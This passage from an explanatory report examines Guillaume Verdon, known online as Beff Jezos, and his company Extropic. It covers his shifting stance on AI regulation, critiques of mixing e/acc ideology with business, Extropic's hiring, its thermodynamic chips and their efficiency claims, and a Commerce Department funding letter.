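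Verdon said that his views had evolved from wanting pure decentralization to thinking that some balance was necessary. He said there might be a case for some AI regulation, but every current proposal had the wrong scope and "for now" it was best to have none. His position had changed less than this suggests, because he had already accepted light central control in February 2024, using the same example of the Federal Reserve, and he still advised lawmakers to do nothing. He also kept the Second Amendment idea and now wanted the First Amendment to protect "synthetic speech".

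His attitude to his opponents changed more, though unevenly. In 2024 he had described AI-safety thinkers as "non technical pseudo philosophers" in think tanks funded by the big AI companies. In 2026 he said he had come to Berkeley for a synthesis of the two sides, told EAs "I know you mean well" and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person. He worried that power-seekers would take over the institutions such people built. He also joked that he asks people who fear AI whether they have an anxiety disorder.

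He mentioned Extropic by name only once, but he returned to its technology several times. He presented his move from quantum computing to thermodynamic chips as an example of e/acc's advice to do whatever most helps civilization climb the Kardashev scale. And he dealt with the apparent conflict between a movement that wants to use more energy and a company that wants to save it:

total intelligence = power used × intelligence per watt

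E/acc is supposed to raise the first factor and Extropic the second. This answer changes the goal. Verdon had argued earlier in the interview that energy capture was the best measure of progress, but here he called intelligence "the ultimate good". Under this formula, a civilization could double its intelligence without using any more energy.

### When the prophet sells chips

People who complain that Verdon mixes ideology and business may mean that Jezos's fame brings Extropic more attention than its results justify. No named critic has clearly made this argument. Leahy and Mowshowitz criticized the movement, not the chips. The New Atlantis quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru on e/acc's "fanaticism + god complex", but she was reacting to the movement's launch in 2022, before the public knew that Jezos had a company.

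Verdon's theory makes the charge plausible. He said in 2024 that "memes are upstream of capital and technology", and in 2026 that collective beliefs steer both money and talent. But he was talking about technology in general, and he passed up a chance to advertise in the X discussion after the Leahy debate, where he said he didn't talk about Extropic much and put off discussing its technology. Whether the company deserved the attention it got depends on how well its chips work, which can't be judged from the interviews.

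A different complaint is that Verdon stands to gain from the deregulation he advocates. Again, no prominent critic has made this complaint on the record, though it is the easiest of these charges to support. In the discussion that AlphaGrowth transcribed, he opposed rules that would require people to register graphics processors like guns or would put government back doors in hardware. Such rules could also apply to a new kind of AI chip. On Manifold, he said he wanted everyone to own a computer that runs a personal AI, which would greatly benefit a company selling efficient ones. He admitted a bias when he predicted that physics-based computing would drive the next boom, saying, "I'm pushing my own effort here."

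Verdon replies that big AI companies want safety rules to keep out competitors, a charge he had long made as Jezos. This is a fair concern about any licensing scheme, since small firms find it harder to pay for compliance, and it would apply to Extropic as a newcomer. But a commercial motive would discredit Extropic's case against regulation as much as OpenAI's case for it. It's more useful to judge each rule by how much harm it would prevent and how much it would reduce competition, since a rule can protect both incumbents and the public.

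Critics can also object that appeals to physics make both e/acc and Extropic sound more authoritative than they are. Mowshowitz made this argument about e/acc when he wished that Verdon would not get so carried away with physics metaphors. No named critic has extended it to Extropic's chip marketing.

Verdon uses his physics training to put critics at a disadvantage. In the 2024 discussion he said that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, start from bad assumptions and would have to learn physics to see why. Two years later he compared people who find e/acc insufficiently human-centered to those who yelled at Galileo. He also said that people resist both his chips and his philosophy because brains reject evidence that would force them to revise too much. That may be true of some skeptics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

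He said of theories in physics, "If it doesn't agree with reality, it's basically trash". Engineers can at least test his chips by that standard, by measuring how much energy they use for a given task.

Verdon said he stayed anonymous because people should judge ideas apart from their author, and this is also his broader answer to questions about his motives. He is right about public arguments like the one about rules that protect incumbents, since anyone can examine them without knowing who made them. The principle is harder to apply to posts that he wrote in whatever style would spread best, because their popularity is weak evidence that the ideas are good. It doesn't work for claims that listeners have to take on trust. When he talked on Manifold about getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, his audience had no measurements to judge, and it mattered that he was selling the chip.

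## Recruiting, product launches and government money, 2024 to 2026

### Whom Extropic hires

When Verdon described what he looked for in recruits on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he didn't mention e/acc. He wanted people with "very high fluid intelligence that aren't overspecialized", because they would have to learn unfamiliar subjects quickly and teach each other. Someone who had spent three or four years improving one subsystem would not fit, and neither would someone who waited for instructions. He explained that no textbook covered what the company was building, and that he had to get AI researchers and physicists to understand one another. He came closest to asking about beliefs when he said that recruits should be open-minded.

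Extropic's job advertisements partly match this description. Its careers page invites "pioneering scientists and engineers" to work on everything from fundamental physics to circuit boards and Python code. *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for a senior machine learning job in Boston paying $150,000 to $250,000 a year, says new hires must "quickly become experts" in the company's hardware, software, physics and math. That sounds like Verdon's fast learner. But applicants also need publications at top machine learning conferences and experience training high-performance models, and the company prefers knowledge of subjects as narrow as random matrix theory. By October 2025 it was also looking for experienced designers of mixed-signal circuits, which combine analog and digital parts. Although Verdon had described fast learners when Extropic was at the "pioneering stage", the company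 needed specialists to get a large chip made.

The residency program is closer to what he described. Under the title *Thermo ML Resident*, Extropic advertises part-time and full-time places in San Francisco for junior scientists, at $75,000 to $150,000 a year. Residents need scientific Python skills, a strong grasp of probability and linear algebra, and a project or paper that shows hands-on work. Conference publications help but are not required, so the company can take on people before they have specialized.

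None of these texts includes a question about applicants' views on e/acc or AI regulation. Neither do the listings on Built In's *Extropic*, a jobs page that lists 19 employees and describes work on circuit layout, simulation and hardware testing. E/acc may still affect who applies, because anyone who looks up the chief executive before an interview will quickly find Beff Jezos. That may attract some candidates and put off others, but neither effect would show in an advertisement.

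No Extropic employee is known to have said that e/acc drew them to the company. Deep Tech Week's biography of Verdon, which lists him under his own name, credits his persona with attracting talent but doesn't name anyone it attracted. The senior people whose backgrounds are public are connected to him through work or study. According to the company's December 2023 post, McCourt met Verdon through TensorFlow Quantum. Christopher Chamberland, the principal architect, had led quantum computer design at Amazon's cloud division and IBM, and earned his doctorate at the Waterloo institute where Verdon had also studied. In the same post, Extropic said several key members had come from "a scientific exodus from quantum computing".

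Those people had already joined when Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos. Until then, an ordinary follower of Jezos could not have known where to apply. Recruiting may have changed since. On a staff of about 20, even two or three hires from the movement would matter.

### The chips and the efficiency figures

Extropic presented superconducting chips in its March 2024 Litepaper, then announced its first silicon chip on October 29, 2025. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) introduced the thermodynamic sampling unit (TSU), the company's name for chips that output random samples from a probability distribution set by the user. It also introduced XTR-0, a desktop system for experiments, built around a prototype chip called X0.

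The basic component is the "pbit", or probabilistic bit, a circuit whose voltage wanders at random between two levels that stand for 0 and 1. A control voltage sets how much of its time it spends at each. A single pbit is just a random number generator. Pbits become useful when engineers connect them so that the odds for each one depend on its neighbors. In the standard version of such a model, the probability that pbit i is 1 is

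P(xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ))

Here bᵢ is the pbit's bias, xⱼ is the current value of neighbor j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection. To train a model, engineers adjust the biases and connections until the patterns the network tends to produce resemble real data. The chip then generates new samples by repeatedly updating its pbits, a method called Gibbs sampling. Each pbit needs input only from nearby circuits, which saves energy because ordinary chips use most of their energy moving bits along wires.

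The much larger Z1 followed in summer 2026. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the chip has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbors, is less than 12 millimeters wide and uses under one watt. The company had finished the design and sent it for manufacture, and it promised early access in 2027. It also plans a cluster of a billion pbits, which would take about 3,700 of these chips.

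On September 4, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduced AI models designed to run partly on Z1. They resemble transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, but have far fewer connections because the chip's wiring is sparse. Conventional programmable chips called FPGAs handle the operations that Z1 can't.

Extropic compares its technology with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI today. Its main energy claims have different kinds of evidence behind them:

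| Claim | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pbits generate randomness with orders of magnitude less energy than earlier designs | October 2025 | Manufactured test circuits |
| A new type of generative model could be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than modern algorithms on GPUs | October 2025 | Simulations of small sections of a future chip, on small benchmarks |
| Suitable programs could run on thermodynamic hardware up to 10,000 times more efficiently than on GPUs | Summer 2026 | Modelled chips; no energy measurements from a working Z1 |
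| Z1T models are over 100 times more efficient than GPUs | September 2026 | Energy estimates for Z1 chips working with FPGAs |

Only the first claim comes from hardware Extropic had built. The 10,000 and 100 figures are for different models, so the drop doesn't mean the technology got worse. Extropic paid an independent researcher to replicate the October study and published the code, but repeating a simulation can't show how a finished chip will perform. The 10,000-fold improvement Verdon talked about on Manifold is the same size as the simulated one.

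Extropic is fairly open about these limits in its technical posts. The October post says "could be" and cites simulations, and the Z1T post calls the work a "preliminary investigation". The company was less careful in a July 2026 press release, which says TSUs "can achieve" orders-of-magnitude gains on key AI workloads and doesn't mention simulation.

### Alien computers and a rebellion

The October 2025 post is much plainer than the "transmission from the future" the company had used to introduce itself. In a passage it introduces with the words "Like other AI companies", Extropic calls AI "a fundamental driver of civilizational progress" and looks forward to new drugs, better weather forecasts and self-driving cars. Most people who run AI companies would agree with all of this, as would an e/acc supporter.

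Extropic brought back more of its old style with Z1. It urged developers and hackers to "Join the Thermo AI algorithmic rebellion" and announced, "We are in the foothills of thermodynamic general intelligence." It showed the Z1 card in near-black under a polished gold lattice and called the look "biomorphic design for bio-inspired hardware". In 2023 the company had promised to build a supercomputer "like an alien would", and it now joked that people had responded to the previous launch with "Cool alien computer, but how am I supposed to program this thing?"

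Verdon had also called e/acc "rebellious" when Fridman asked him whether it was a cult, but the rebellion in the Z1 post is against GPUs. Extropic wants programmers to move their models to a new kind of chip and gives them free software to help them start. Many startups with no interest in e/acc call themselves rebels, so the word alone is weak evidence of the movement's influence.

The slogan "Self-assembling intelligence from the future" is more distinctive. It is the answer to "What will you be doing?" in an advertisement on the recruitment site Standout for an experimental physicist to test Extropic's chips. It closely follows the wording of the December 2023 post, which was headlined "Extropic assembles itself from the future" and ended with the announcement that the hardware's "self-assembly process has already begun".

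Nick Land, the philosopher whom Roose connected with e/acc, had used a similar image 30 years earlier. His 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", quoted in d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. A New Yorker article, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), explains that in Land's story the AI has come back in time to assemble itself from "enemy resources", meaning humanity.

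Extropic's 2023 post also describes a machine from the future that assembles itself, and it credits the "techno-capital machine" with helping. The resemblance to Land is probably deliberate, but neither article mentions Extropic, and Verdon is not known to have named Land as the source. The language could also come from physics. The same post says that the company takes inspiration from self-organization in living things, and McCourt had studied self-organizing systems at MIT. If Extropic did borrow from Land, it left out his prediction that "Nothing human makes it out of the near future" and instead promises people cheaper AI.

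### Beff Jezos, founder of Extropic

Extropic does not mention Jezos in its launch posts or job advertisements, but other organizations often introduce Verdon under both names. *Gill Verdon*, a biography on the site of the Atlas Society, which promotes Ayn Rand's philosophy of Objectivism, first describes Extropic and its energy-efficient processors. It then gives Verdon's pseudonym and says that he leads e/acc, which it calls "techno-progressive". The RAISE Summit, a technology conference, uses an identical biography, so Verdon or his staff probably supplied the text. If so, he chooses to mention the persona even when he appears as Extropic's chief executive.

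Deep Tech Week went further and gave him a second speaker entry under the pseudonym. *Beff Jezos*, last indexed in May 2026, lists Jezos as "Founder, Extropic". It says Verdon blends "rigorous science, memetic warfare, and post-humanist vision", and covers his chips and the movement in one paragraph. Reason had described him similarly for its December 2024 interview, as "Based Beff Jezos, co-founder of Extropic".

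Reason also quoted a Jezos post that contrasts e/acc with people who claim to be building an artificial god: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". "We" could mean the movement, which jokingly treats thermodynamics as its god, or the company, which builds thermodynamic computers. A Jezos follower who knows about Extropic can read the post as an advertisement, although it doesn't name a product.

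Event organizers want to attract an audience, so they have their own reason to use the better-known name. The biographies show that the persona still helps introduce the company in public, but not whether it brings in customers or staff.

### The Commerce Department letter

On July 29, 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The money would come from the research program of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes the American chip industry. The full amount would be more than five times the seed round. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* puts the total for all seven at $874 million. Extropic's share is the fourth largest, far below the $300 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

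The company doesn't have the money yet, because the letter is non-binding and payment depends on a final agreement and on Extropic meeting project milestones. The department will review each company further before making an award, and will take a non-controlling minority stake in each. Extropic wrote "$75 Million" in its headline, without "up to", and explained only near the end of the release that the letter is non-binding. On November 24, the department announced a final award of up to $38 million to another company, Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a final award for Extropic by early December.

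Extropic would use the funding to start its first Z1 clusters, test them on generative AI and develop Z1.5, a new version made at an American factory. It says its chips don't need the smallest transistors, so American factories could make them on older production lines with spare capacity. It has already made versions of X0 at two different factories, which suggests it can move the design between factories. This is a reasonable industrial case that doesn't depend on e/acc.

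The release is strongly patriotic, and its illustration is an American flag with gold stripes on a near-black background. Verdon says he is proud to work with the Trump administration and wants to "help return the United States to compute dominance". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the administration is "accelerating America's innovation engine", which sounds like e/acc, but the department used the same quotation in its announcement for all seven companies.

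In one passage closer to Verdon's own thinking, Extropic says a nation's strength will depend on the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Verdon gave the same formula on Manifold, but he applied it to civilization as a whole, while Extropic uses it in the release to argue for funding one country's chips. The formula doesn't prove that e/acc shaped the application, because multiplying energy by efficiency is ordinary arithmetic. It does show Extropic using Verdon's argument for accelerating civilization to seek funding from Washington.

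In 2023 he had been much less keen on government spending. He told Fridman that he preferred capitalism to "giving all our money to the government" and leaving officials to decide how to spend it. He argued that successful investors had shown they could allocate capital, whereas politicians won elections because they "speak the best on TV". He thought people who wanted to change the world should start companies rather than pressure politicians or create nonprofits. As late as October 2025, nine months before it celebrated the prospect of federal money, Extropic said that energy production needed "the support of a nation-state" but that "a dozen people in a garage outside Boston" could build efficient computers.

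This doesn't strictly contradict Verdon's earlier objection to giving the government all the money. A founder can dislike subsidies but still apply for one that competitors may get. He could also argue that funding an unusual chip adds to the variety of AI hardware, which he has long wanted. But he had doubted whether politicians could judge where capital should go, and this program relies on government officials to choose companies. The equity stake would give taxpayers a share of any profit, but officials would still choose the companies.

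Under the heading "Replaying the playbook that built Silicon Valley", Extropic defends the funding by pointing out that federal programs were the first large customers for early integrated circuits. It says government helped to build the chip industry as "first customer and first investor". The comparison with those customers is imperfect because they were buying chips, while the planned money would pay Extropic to develop its technology. The release doesn't mention Verdon's earlier views, and he is not known to have explained elsewhere how the funding fits with them.

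Extropic apparently launched the Z1 soon after the letter. It had promised a technical update "in the coming days", and the launch post repeats some of the release's wording, including that brute-force scaling "cannot be the endgame". The company therefore seems to have invited developers to join a rebellion within days of thanking the Trump administration for its support.

Trade publications covered the letter as chip news. Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026) discussed Extropic alongside companies working on memory and optical connections. It said the funds "were given" to the seven companies, although none had yet received a final award. No critic or news report is known to have connected the letter with e/acc or with Verdon's 2023 remarks about government spending.
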